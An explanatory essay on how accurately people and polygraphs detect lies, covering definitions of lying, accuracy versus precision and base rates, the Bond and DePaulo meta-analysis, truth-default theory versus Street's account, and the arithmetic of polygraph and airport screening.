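# How well people and machines detect lies in conversation, and what an accusation is worth

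## What it means to detect a lie, and how detection is measured

Lie detection, which most researchers call deception detection, means trying to work out whether a speaker believes what they are saying. Police officers, border guards, card players and jurors all do it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) points out that American courts exclude both lie-detecting machines and deception experts, and that judges instruct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". In the research literature, a "judge" is anyone who has to label a statement as a lie or the truth, and the word now covers software too.

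There are at least six ways to measure how well a judge detects lies. A judge can improve on some of these measures while getting worse on others, and all of them depend on what one counts as a lie.

### What counts as a lie

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) starts from the traditional one, in which a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it.

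The traditional definition of lying excludes honest error. Someone who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are no weapons. The definition also counts some true statements as lies. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks the man is somewhere else, but he turns out to be in the cemetery. Ibbieta lied under this definition, although a fact-checker would have marked his statement true. A falsehood about something the speaker must have known is usually good evidence of a lie, but checking whether a statement is true is different from checking whether it is a lie.

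The definition also excludes omissions, because a person who keeps quiet makes no statement, and misleading truths, which philosophers call palters. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Mary is trying to deceive John without lying to him, so a judge would be right to say "she is hiding something" but wrong to call her answer a lie.

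Some writers define lying differently. The psychologist Paul Ekman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites among the objectors, counts deliberate concealment as lying. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, the economist Joel Sobel (2019) defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes is false, whatever the speaker hopes to achieve by it. He defines deception separately, as leaving the listener with worse beliefs than another available message would have. Sobel's definition turns most ironic remarks into lies, which seems a serious drawback, but some evidence supports his emphasis on belief. The linguists Coleman and Kay gave people eight short stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker disbelieved it and whether the speaker meant to deceive. The speaker's disbelief had the most influence on whether readers called the statement a lie.

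A lie is still a lie even if it fools nobody. Measuring detection depends on this, because otherwise a statement would stop counting as a lie once a listener saw through it.

### When the speaker wants to be believed

Asher, Paul and Venant (2016), in *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts*, start from speakers who cannot assume that their interests coincide, whereas much of the theory of conversation assumes that people are trying to help each other. A conversation is adversarial in this sense when the speaker gains by being believed, whether or not the statement is true, and the listener loses by believing something false. Examples include questioning a suspect and asking a poker player about their hand.

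In Buller and Burgoon's 1996 theory of face-to-face deception, as summarised by Bond and DePaulo, deceivers adapt to signs of suspicion, and their targets react in turn to signs that the deceiver has noticed. This can make any cue, meaning a feature of behaviour or wording that a judge takes as a sign of lying, less reliable, because a liar who knows about the cue can try to suppress it. A speaker can also deceive by telling the truth to someone who expects a lie. In an old joke about two travellers leaving Moscow, Pavel says he is going to Pinsk, and Trofim calls him a liar for saying so, because Pavel really is going to Pinsk and said it only to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk.

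Adversarial speakers mix truths with lies, so the base rate, the share that is in fact deceptive, depends on whether one counts speakers or statements. Suppose ten suspects make ten statements each, and two of the suspects tell three lies each. Then 20% of the speakers are deceptive, but only 6% of the statements are. Anyone who reports a base rate therefore has to say which they counted.

Speakers decide what to say partly by considering what the listener can check. A statement is verifiable if the judge, or someone the judge can ask, could check it against independent evidence. "I took the 9:15 train" is verifiable if the railway keeps ticket records, while "I was feeling tired" mostly is not. Sobel describes an extreme case, the disclosure game, in which the penalty for a false claim is so large that nobody makes one, though speakers can still withhold information. A listener with good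 records should therefore expect fewer outright lies and more vagueness.

In research on everyday life that Levine summarises in *Deception and Deception Detection*, people discovered most lies afterwards, through a confession or some piece of evidence, and very few on the spot by watching the speaker.

Measuring how well a judge detects lies requires ground truth, an independent record of which statements were lies. This can be easy to get in an experiment, since the researcher may have told each speaker whether to lie. Elsewhere the record has to come from confessions, documents or later discoveries, so it will miss lies that nobody uncovered. If a judge correctly identifies one of those lies, the judgment will be scored as an error.

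### The four outcomes of a judgement

Suppose a judge hears 100 statements, of which 20 are lies. Each judgement has one of four outcomes:

| | Judge says "lie" | Judge says "honest" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 lies | 18 hits | 2 misses |
| 80 truths | 24 false alarms | 56 correct clearances |

The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Machine-learning researchers call it recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of truthful statements that the judge calls lies, here 24 out of 80, or 30%. Each rate comes from a single row of the table, so adding more truths or more lies does not by itself change either rate.

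Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right. Here that is 18 lies plus 56 truths out of 100 statements, or 74%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies (90%) and the accuracy on truths (70%), which is 80% whatever the mix of lies and truths.

Precision is the share of accusations that are correct. The judge made 42 accusations and 18 were right, so precision is 43%, less than half the hit rate. Precision is the figure that matters to a person who is accused, or to anyone deciding whether to act on the accusation. It is easy to hear that the judge catches 90% of lies and wrongly conclude that 90% of the people the judge accuses are lying.

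The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For this judge it is 90% divided by 30%, or 3, so the judge is three times as likely to make an accusation when a statement is a lie as when it is true. Another judge with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would have the same ratio. An accusation from either would be equally strong evidence, although the second judge would miss four times as many lies.

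Some judges give a probability instead of a yes or no, which makes it possible to measure their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and results. If a well-calibrated judge says "70% likely to be a lie" about 50 statements, about 35 of them should be lies. However, a judge who knew the base rate and answered "20%" every time would be perfectly calibrated on these 100 statements without detecting any lies. This is one reason to use scoring rules, formulas that grade each stated probability once the truth is known.

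### From an accusation to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in odds:

odds of a lie after the accusation = odds of a lie before it × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains the rule through a medical test with the same rates as the judge above. With 20 lies to 80 truths, the prior odds of a lie are 1 to 4. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of both turns these odds into a probability of 3/7, or 43%, which is the precision already counted from the table. The advantage of the rule is that if the judge moves to a place where lies are more or less common, one can keep the ratio and replace only the prior odds.

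Overall accuracy has a formula of its own, which the communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine published in 2001:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

For the judge above this is 0.70 × 0.80 plus 0.90 × 0.20, or 74% again.

### The same judge at 50% and at 5%

Now take a much weaker judge, who catches 47% of lies and clears 61% of truths. These are the averages that Bond and DePaulo calculated from experiments on people without special training or aids. Give this judge 2,000 statements, first with half of them lies and then with one in twenty:

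| | 50% lies | 5% lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 470 of 1,000 | 47 of 100 |
| Truths cleared | 610 of 1,000 | 1,159 of 1,900 |
| Truths called lies | 390 | 741 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% | 54% |
| Precision | 55% | 6% |

The judge's ability is the same in the right-hand column. Overall accuracy is higher because it is a weighted average of accuracy on truths and on lies, and truths, which this judge identifies more accurately, now make up a larger share of the statements. If lies became rarer still, overall accuracy would rise towards 61%, the judge's accuracy on truths alone.

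Precision, the share of accusations that are correct, falls when lies become rarer. When lies drop from half of all statements to 5%, there are a tenth as many lies to catch and nearly twice as many truthful statements open to a false alarm. Since 47% of lies and 39% of truthful statements draw an accusation, the likelihood ratio is 47% over 39%, or about 1.2. If half the statements are lies, an accusation moves the odds of a lie from even to 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 55%. If only 5% are lies, the prior odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 1.2 raises the probability of a lie from 5% to 6%.

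The rise in accuracy comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge statements honest whether or not they are. Levine measures it as the share of messages judged honest, which he reports is always above half in his own research. Judges with this bias score better on truths than on lies, which he calls the veracity effect. A suspicious judge with the two rates swapped, catching 61% of lies and clearing 47% of truths, would also score 54% when half the statements are lies. If only 5% were lies, that judge's accuracy would drop to 48%, and precision would still be about 6%.

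Accuracy depends mostly on performance on the larger class, as *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found in simulations. If 5% of the 2,000 statements were lies, someone who believed them all would be right 95% of the time but would never catch a liar. At that base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to reach 19 for an accusation to be as likely right as wrong. To reach that ratio while still catching only 47% of lies, the judge would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 39% to about 2.5%.

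Balanced accuracy is the same in both columns, and Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between automated judges partly for that reason. However, they want to compare how common a behaviour is in different AI models, not decide what to do about a single accusation. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 items break a rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%), but B has the higher precision (41% to 32%) and the higher likelihood ratio (about 7.5 to 5.2). A is therefore the better choice for estimating how much lying goes on, but B is better for someone who has to act on a single accusation, because its accusations are more often correct.

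This arithmetic assumes that the hit rate and the false-alarm rate stay fixed as lies become rarer. Whether that holds for people has to be tested, and most experiments cannot test it because they use equal numbers of truths and lies, a split that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) describes as "ubiquitous". Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the split in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths, as the formula predicts for fixed rates, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

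*Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to Judee Burgoon, sets out a dispute over the model behind that prediction. On the rival theory, listeners are sensitive to whether a speaker is being truthful, and taking part in the conversation changes how strongly the base rate matters. If that theory is right, rates measured on people watching a recording may not apply to people taking part in the conversation. A judge who knew that lies were rare might also accuse less often, which would probably lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Precision would improve only if the false-alarm rate fell by a larger proportion than the hit rate.

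## Strangers judged on video, half of them lying

Most of what psychologists know about people's hit rates and false-alarm rates comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers ask volunteers, usually students, to lie or tell the truth about their opinions or about something they have seen or done. They film the answers and play them to other volunteers, who call each one a lie or the truth. Because the researchers decide who lies, they know almost for certain which answers are lies. The judges only see and hear a stranger for about a minute and cannot check anything the stranger says.

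Bond and DePaulo collected the English-language reports of such experiments that they could find up to 2005. They found 206 documents, the oldest from 1941. In a typical study, 41 judges each watched 16 speakers make one statement apiece, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. Of the 384 separate groups of judges, 343 saw equal numbers of lies and truths. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies that trained or aided the judges and studies in which the judges already knew the speakers.

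On average, the 24,483 judges were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Accuracy varied little from study to study. Half of the groups of judges averaged between 50% and 58%, fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%, and the best group reached 73%. The extreme results came from studies with few judgements, as one would expect if they were due to chance. One of the largest studies, with 10,304 judgements, found an average accuracy of 54.3%.

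Some conditions affect accuracy slightly. Judges who saw silent video were right 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance, while those who also had sound were right 54% of the time. Judges did better with a written transcript than with silent video. Judges who had seen the speaker before scored 56%, against 52% for those who had not, and speakers who had no time to prepare were slightly easier to judge correctly.

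Speakers with a special reason to want to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. On silent video, judges called 54% of unmotivated speakers truthful but only 47% of motivated ones. This effect matters most for adversarial conversation, where an innocent suspect has as much reason to want to be believed as a guilty one, so nervousness about being disbelieved will often mislead a judge. In controlled experiments, judges were slightly better at telling liars from truth-tellers when the speakers were motivated, but the comparison across all studies showed no clear gain in accuracy.

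Accuracy also stayed within a few points of 50% in studies of murderers' lies and lies told to lovers. Bond and DePaulo cite these studies in reply to critics who say laboratory lies are trivial. They are more concerned that the judges have to decide on the spot, know nothing of the speaker's motives, and cannot ask a third party. The 54% therefore measures how well people detect lies from a stranger's words and manner alone.

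Bond and DePaulo also argue that this ability is not negligible. Measured against the spread of scores between judges, the difference between how people rate truths and lies is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This is a reasonable point about psychology, but accusations were still often wrong. In the experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths, about 56% of accusations were correct.

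### Professionals and "truth wizards"

Most of the people judging were students, but Bond and DePaulo also had data on 2,842 people who deal with liars for a living, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. In nineteen studies that showed the same statements to professionals and lay people, the difference in accuracy was close to zero and, if anything, favoured the lay people. Professionals were more suspicious, calling 52% of statements honest, compared with 56% for everyone else.

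A few individuals could still be much better at detecting lies than the average for their profession, but short tests produce high scorers by chance. Someone whose true accuracy is 54% will get between 7 and 10 answers right on a 16-statement test about two thirds of the time, and will occasionally get 13 or more. In 2008 Bond and DePaulo published a second meta-analysis, which examined differences between individuals. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) summarises it as showing that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies.

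Paul Ekman and the psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan tested about 20,000 people from many occupations and identified 50 "truth wizards", who spotted lies with at least 80% accuracy. O'Sullivan described the wizards as unusually alert to facial expressions, body language and ways of talking. In 2007 Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied that chance could explain the scores and that nobody had presented convincing evidence that such wizards exist.

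A rough calculation shows why they were worried. Suppose 20,000 people with a true accuracy of 54% each take one 16-statement test. About 470 of them will get at least 13 right (81%) through luck alone. If the researchers require the same score on a second test, only about 11 will remain. The figures for Ekman and O'Sullivan's own tests would be different, but any search for rare talent has this problem, and retesting the high scorers is the remedy.

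In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008), who is not the Bond of the meta-analyses, reported two experiments in which students and law-enforcement staff judged videotaped statements by paroled felons. He planned from the start to assess any experts twice, with four tests. Out of 234 people he found two, both correctional officers, who were over 80% accurate in the first assessment. A few exceptional judges may therefore exist, but they would be too rare to change the average, and an organisation would need a lot of repeated testing to find them.

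### Do judges use the wrong cues, or are the cues weak?

Researchers have offered two explanations for the low accuracy. One is that people look for the wrong cues. When a survey in 58 countries asked people how they can tell that someone is lying, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact. Gaze is almost useless as a sign of lying. *Deception detection research*, a philosopher's review of the field, treats such beliefs as part of a "folk theory" of lying and criticises philosophers who have built accounts of testimony on it. If reliance on the wrong cues explains the low accuracy, teaching people better ones should help a lot.

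The other explanation is that liars behave much like people telling the truth. A 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues covered 158 possible cues in 120 studies, and most had little or no connection with lying. Liars tended to give fewer details, tell somewhat less plausible stories and speak in a higher pitch, but these differences were small. If the cues are weak, even a judge who knew all of them would make many mistakes.

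To decide between the two explanations, we need to know which cues people really use, and people may not know this themselves. Hartwig and Bond therefore looked at which speakers judges disbelieved, rather than at what judges said about their methods. They combined 153 groups of speakers from 128 documents and calculated how strongly each cue correlated with being called a liar. They then compared these figures with DePaulo's figures for actual lying. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, 1 or −1 means a perfect one, and a negative number means that more of the cue goes with honesty.

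| Cue | Correlation with being judged a liar | Correlation with actually lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Seems ambivalent | .49 | .19 |
| Tells a plausible story | −.47 | −.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | .43 | .14 |
| Gives details | −.37 | −.20 |
| Seems nervous | .30 | .12 |
| Looks away | .28 | .05 |
| Makes eye contact | −.15 | .00 |

Judges relied on eye contact much less than they claim to. They were influenced more by whether the speaker seemed competent and whether the story was plausible. Across the 57 cues with data on both judgments and actual lying, the cues that made people look dishonest tended to accompany actual dishonesty (r = .59). Judges never reliably treated a sign of honesty as a sign of lying, or the reverse. But they reacted too strongly to the cues: the average cue was nearly three times as closely related to their verdicts as to the truth.

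Competence seems to be an exception to the good match between the cues judges use and the cues that indicate lying. Judges strongly distrusted people who seemed incompetent, although seeming incompetent had almost no relationship to lying. The estimate of that relationship comes from only three studies with 90 speakers, so it could easily change.

Hartwig and Bond then used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s for judgements made from uncertain evidence. A doctor diagnosing cancer from symptoms is one example. The model splits a judge's accuracy into three parts. One is how well a combination of cues predicts who is lying. Another is how well the same kind of cues predicts whom the judges will disbelieve. The last is how closely those two sets of predictions agree, which shows whether judges give the cues the right relative weights. Multiplied together,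 they give the correlation between verdicts and the truth:

.21 (accuracy) = .36 (cues predict lies) × .63 (cues predict verdicts) × .93 (the predictions match)

If judges weighted the cues perfectly, the .93 would become 1 and accuracy would rise from .21 to only .23. If they also applied those weights with perfect consistency, accuracy would reach .36, the maximum possible with these cues. In studies of other kinds of judgement, cues predict the right answer with a correlation of about .80, and with cues that good the same imperfect judges would reach .47. So the main obstacle is that liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike.

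This calculation has a weakness, because Hartwig and Bond inferred the .93 instead of measuring it. They divided the overall accuracy by the other two numbers, which came from different sets of studies, and had to assume that judges pick up nothing useful beyond the cues that researchers recorded. When they replaced this assumption with values typical of other fields, the match fell to between .73 and .86, which leaves more room for judges to be using the wrong cues. But even at .73, perfect weighting would raise accuracy only to about .27, so the conclusion still holds.

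Courses on body language are therefore unlikely to achieve much, and training studies have found only modest improvements. Hartwig and Bond think it is more promising to make liars and truth-tellers behave differently from each other, for example through the way an interviewer asks questions.

### Transparent liars and honest-looking people

Weak cues explain why accuracy is low, but not why it is consistently a few points above 50%. Levine suggests this is because a small share of people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most people lie well enough that judges can only guess.

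Bond and DePaulo's averages give a rough estimate of how many bad liars this would take. Judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truthful statements lies. Suppose they always catch transparent liars, but accuse good liars at the same 39% rate as honest people because they cannot tell the two apart. About 13% of liars would then have to be transparent to bring the hit rate up to 47%. Of every 47 lies caught, 13 would come from transparent liars and the other 34 would be lucky guesses. If transparent liars sometimes escape, as they presumably do, there would have to be more of them.

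Levine's other suggestion concerns demeanour, the general impression a person makes. Some people seem more honest than others, and he and his colleagues traced the difference to a combination of 11 behaviours and impressions. For most people, how honest they seem is unrelated to whether they are telling the truth. As a result, people believe a confident, friendly liar and accuse an awkward person who is telling the truth.

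This fits well with the lens-model results. Judges' verdicts are fairly predictable from behaviour (.63) because judges respond to much the same impressions, but they respond largely to the speaker's usual manner. This could also explain why having seen a speaker before helps a little, since a judge who knows that someone always fidgets can discount the fidgeting.

Demeanour can also skew the experiments. In a study with only 16 speakers, two or three unusually believable ones can shift the results, and adding more judges will not fix this, because the same people will fool them too. Levine, Daiku and Masip argued in a 2022 paper, listed in Levine's *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)*, that the number of speakers and the total number of judgements matter more than sample size. Many individual findings in this field, especially the surprising ones, therefore deserve less confidence than you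 might expect from studies with hundreds of judges.

### Truth-default theory and the share of lies

Truth bias produces the veracity effect, here the gap between 61% accuracy on truths and 47% on lies. Levine proposes in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that the bias arises because people presume honesty when they communicate. Listeners don't normally consider that a statement might be a lie until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive or a contradiction with known facts. If the trigger is strong enough, they start looking for evidence. Otherwise, they keep presuming honesty. Levine considers this sensible, even though liars will occasionally fool people, because most communication is honest and people who questioned everything would find it hard to cooperate or learn from each other.

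Experiments may understate how trusting people are, because the researcher asks "lie or truth?" after every clip and so raises a possibility that listeners would usually ignore. Bond and DePaulo make this point about their own finding that judges called 56% of statements honest on average. In the studies where judges talked with the speaker themselves, the figure was 65%. Levine also reports a "probing effect", in which seeing someone answer questions makes observers more likely to believe that person but no more accurate. Only questions chosen to bring out useful information improve accuracy.

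Judges who are made suspicious catch more lies but also accuse more honest people, so their overall accuracy stays about the same. Across Bond and DePaulo's studies, where judges caught more lies, they tended to correctly believe fewer true statements (r = −.53), and the share of statements they believed was unrelated to overall accuracy. The studies differ mainly in how willing judges are to make an accusation, and much less in how well they can tell lies from truths.

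In three experiments, Levine and colleagues varied the share of statements that were true and found that accuracy rose in a straight line with that share, with an average correlation of .61. Most cues have correlations below .2 with lying, so the share of truths the experimenter chooses affects the accuracy score far more than almost anything the speaker does.

The 54% comes from experiments in which half the statements were lies. Bond and DePaulo estimated in 2006 that accuracy would be about 60% where almost nobody lies and 48% where almost everybody does. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, Levine's 2025 reanalysis of their data, uses truth-default theory to examine the consequences of the 50–50 split.

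They also warned, though this gets less attention, that their estimates assume people's readiness to suspect a lie is unrelated to how common lies are. Outside the laboratory, listeners have some idea of where to expect lies. Liars also have some idea of where people will trust them, and those who can choose will go where suspicion is lowest. Lies would then be hardest to catch where listeners feel safe, and a hit rate measured on randomly assigned liars would be too optimistic.

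### Street's rival account

The psychologist Chris Street thinks truth bias is a guess, not a default. His account, ALIED (short for "adaptive lie detector"; Street, 2015), separates information about the particular statement, such as how detailed it is or whether the speaker later confesses, from expectations about statements in general, such as "salespeople often lie to me" or "most people are honest". According to Street, people use the particular information when it is good and fall back on general expectations when it is poor. Since cues to lying are usually poor and most people usually tell the truth, the result is a truth bias.

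Street has several objections to truth-default theory. Its list of triggers is open-ended, so after any accusation one can say that a trigger must have been present, which makes the theory hard to test. A default should also make disbelief slower or more tiring than belief, but in some experiments people who expected lies disbelieved statements just as quickly and easily. And the truth bias shrank when Street and Daniel Richardson let judges answer "unsure", as one would expect if many of the "honest" verdicts in other experiments were guesses by people who had to choose.

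*Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* (Street, Bischof and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people rely more on their expectations when a cue is weak. Participants first learned about four cues, which accompanied truthful statements between 20% and 80% of the time. The researchers then told them whether most people would lie or tell the truth. The paper's subtitle, "Smart Guesses in a Low Diagnostic World", summarizes its view of truth bias.

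The two theories disagree most clearly about people who expect to hear lies. In Levine's theory, accuracy rises in a straight line with the share of truths because judges lean towards belief. Street predicts that if judges expected most speakers to lie, and had only weak cues, accuracy would instead rise with the share of lies. The standard experiments and the three by Levine and colleagues don't settle the matter, because both theories predict that accuracy rises with the share of truths when judges expect honesty. A better test would tell judges to expect mostly lies and then vary how many they hear.

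The evidence on suspicious judges is mixed. Street cites studies in which police officers, who expect suspects to lie, called most statements lies. But the professionals in Bond and DePaulo's data still believed slightly more than half of what they heard, and Street accepts that making people suspicious sometimes reduces truth bias without reversing it. Perhaps a lifetime of mostly honest conversation outweighs an experimenter's hint, which would fit either theory.

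Street's account also has trouble explaining a 2013 experiment by Bond, Howard and colleagues. Judges who were told the speaker's incentives, which in that experiment revealed perfectly who was lying, were almost always right. When judges could also watch the speaker, accuracy fell to just under 80%, because they let the speaker's manner override better evidence. Street replies that the account covers only what people do when good evidence is missing, not how they combine several clues about the same statement. That is fair, but it means the account leaves out a situation that matters a great deal to investigators.

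If Levine is right, the 47% and 61% should hold reasonably well in other places as long as nothing there triggers suspicion. If Street is right, both numbers depend on what judges expect. A judge who moves to a place with a reputation for lying will then catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest people, without being any better at reading them, and researchers would have to measure both rates again in each new setting.

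### How often people lie outside the laboratory

Both theories rely on the claim that most communication is honest. The evidence for this comes mainly from surveys and diaries in which people report their own lies. Bond and DePaulo cite diary research showing that the average person lies several times a day, mostly about small things. Levine considers such averages misleading. In three studies of reported lying in America, published in 2010, he, Kim Serota and Franklin Boster found that most people lie infrequently and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies.

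The average number of lies per person can mislead. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 tell no lies on a given day, 35 tell one each and 5 tell thirteen each. Together they tell 100 lies, an average of one per person, but most of them tell none and five people tell 65.

These surveys count lies per day. Working out what share of statements are lies also requires knowing how many statements people make. If someone makes 300 statements in a day and three are lies, the rate is 1%, far below the 50% in the standard experiment. The surveys also rely on people to report their own lies honestly, and the most prolific liars are the respondents one would trust least to do so. Even so, unreported lies are unlikely to be common enough to bring the rate anywhere near half.

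Besides including too many lies, the standard experiment assigns them to everybody, even volunteers who hate lying and would normally avoid it. Bond and DePaulo list this among the shortcomings of the evidence, because it removes any natural connection between what a person is like and how often they lie. In ordinary life, if a few people tell most of the lies, knowing someone's record probably helps more than watching their face. Judges of strangers on video have no record to consult.

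The laboratory hit rate may also be too high to apply to everyday lies. If Levine is right, much of people's small advantage over guessing comes from transparent liars, who lie badly. These people have good reason to avoid lying when they can, but experiments assign them as many lies as anyone else. Nobody seems to have established how much prolific and transparent liars overlap, but if most everyday lies come from people with plenty of practice, a listener judging by manner alone would catch fewer than the 47% caught in the laboratory.

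## Screening crowds in which liars are rare

Screening means testing everyone in a group, most of whom nobody suspects, to find the few who are hiding something serious. Liars are usually far rarer in screening than in laboratory experiments. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review focused on employee testing, presumes that spies and other major threats are extremely rare among staff at the US Department of Energy's laboratories, perhaps fewer than 1 in 1,000.

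A polygraph records physical reactions such as heart rate while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. Truthful people can fear being disbelieved, and that fear also affects the charts. Screening adds a second difficulty because its questions have to be general. A detective can ask whether someone took a file home yesterday, but a screening examiner has to ask whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An employee who once said too much to a spouse may not know whether the honest answer is yes.

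### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a polygraph test. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar reacts more strongly than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The examiners must also choose a threshold, the strength of reaction at which someone fails. The Council worked out the results for two thresholds, and the other measures follow from its counts:

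| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 99.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, about 200 innocent people fail for every spy who does. The strict threshold cuts this to about 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. It classifies 99.5% of people correctly, but an agency would get 99.9% right by passing everyone untested.

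Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In the Council's model, the reactions of spies and of innocent people form two bell curves of the same width, with the spies' curve centered higher. The curves overlap, so some innocent people react more strongly than some spies. Raising the threshold clears more people from both groups, and lowering it fails more. Only a test that moved the curves further apart could reduce both errors at once.

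By Bayes' rule, a failed test would be as likely to be right as wrong only if spies were 999 times as likely as other people to fail it (a likelihood ratio of 999). In the same model, a threshold strict enough to reach that ratio would catch fewer than one spy in 200. The Council warns against taking its exact figures literally, but it expects the orders of magnitude to hold for any realistic test.

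People who fail the same test are far more likely to be guilty when guilt is common. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. Someone who has seen the polygraph work in criminal cases can therefore easily overestimate how well it would screen an office where nearly all the staff are loyal.

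An index of 0.90 is also generous. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory data, and at that level the model implies that catching eight spies would mean failing about 2,500 innocent people. Even 0.86 is probably too high for screening. All 57 studies behind the Council's estimates concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only one field study, itself flawed, dealt directly with screening job applicants. Trained spies may also be able to control their reactions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow and passed his polygraph tests, said his handler had simply told him to sleep well, stay calm and be friendly to the examiner.

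Passing the test means even less than failing it. An employee who had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy before the test still has a chance of about 1 in 1,250 after passing at the strict threshold. Yet the National Research Council found that many security officials believed a pass clears someone of suspicion, and it worried that agencies would relax their other precautions. Some agencies seemed to be using such strict thresholds. The Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 people tested, about 3%, had reacted significantly or provided substantive information. The Council thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for 15 years, could have taken three such tests in that time and would probably not have been caught until he had done considerable damage.

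False alarms also do damage. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers involved were in effect suspended, some for years. In medicine, a doctor can follow a doubtful screening result with a more accurate test, but no such test exists for spying. The Council therefore advised agencies that insist on screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. How many false alarms an agency can tolerate also depends on the job. Wrongly rejecting a nuclear physicist harms both sides more than wrongly rejecting a baggage screener, who can find similar work more easily.

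### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of the polygraph can accept this arithmetic and still want to keep the test, because it might discourage spies from applying or frighten employees into confessing. The Council thought both effects likely. It also thought they come from people's belief in the machine, so they don't depend on whether it works.

The Council's report based its case for deterrence on field reports and indirect evidence, and the Council was "struck by the lack of scientific evidence" about what makes deterrence stronger or weaker. A test that hardly anyone fails could still deter people who don't know how lenient it is. Confidence in the test scares off would-be spies, but it also persuades officials to trust a passing result. Polygraph tests may also scare off honest applicants who fear being wrongly flagged.

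If deterrence works, it makes detection harder. Suppose it cuts the number of spies from ten to five. That would be good for national security, but the sensitive threshold would then catch four spies along with about 1,600 innocent people, so a failed test would be wrong even more often than before. The remaining spies would also presumably be the ones most confident of beating the test.

There is more direct evidence that screening produces admissions. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that the Defense Department had given over 43,000 polygraph tests in one year, most of them to screen staff and applicants. Most people passed without incident. When a chart showed a significant response, the examiner asked for an explanation, and many people then disclosed damaging information about themselves. An admission is much better evidence than a chart because investigators can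 often check it.

Counting admissions can make screening look more successful than it is. A commentary in Defense One (2025) describes strong applicants who were told that their chart showed an anomaly and then mentioned minor security lapses or casual drug use from decades earlier. These admissions would not have disqualified them, but did change how trustworthy they seemed. A candid person has more to admit under this pressure than a disciplined spy, who has every reason to admit nothing. Measuring the machine's contribution would also require a comparison with equally long interviews without it, because some people would confess to a good interviewer anyway.

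Agencies also use the polygraph against leaks. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages* describes reports that investigators tested senior officers and civilian staff after news stories about US weapons stocks during the war with Iran. Such testing is more like a criminal investigation than routine screening, because the examiners can ask about particular disclosures and fewer people could have made them. George Maschke, a former Army interrogator who failed an FBI polygraph and now campaigns against the test, argues in NewsNation's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation* that officials have used it since the 1990s to frighten sources away from reporters. If he is right, this is also deterrence, but it could silence people with good reasons to speak as well as those who endanger security.

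### Questioning passengers about what they should know

Airports screen far more people than any spy agency. Airport officers have traditionally watched for "suspicious signs", such as nervousness, aggression or an unusual interest in security procedures, while asking every passenger the same scripted questions. In *A new way to spot danger at airports*, Dando (2014) put US spending on such behaviour-detection officers at $200 million a year, although nobody had validated the method. There is little reason to expect it to work, because the cues to lying found in laboratory studies are weak.

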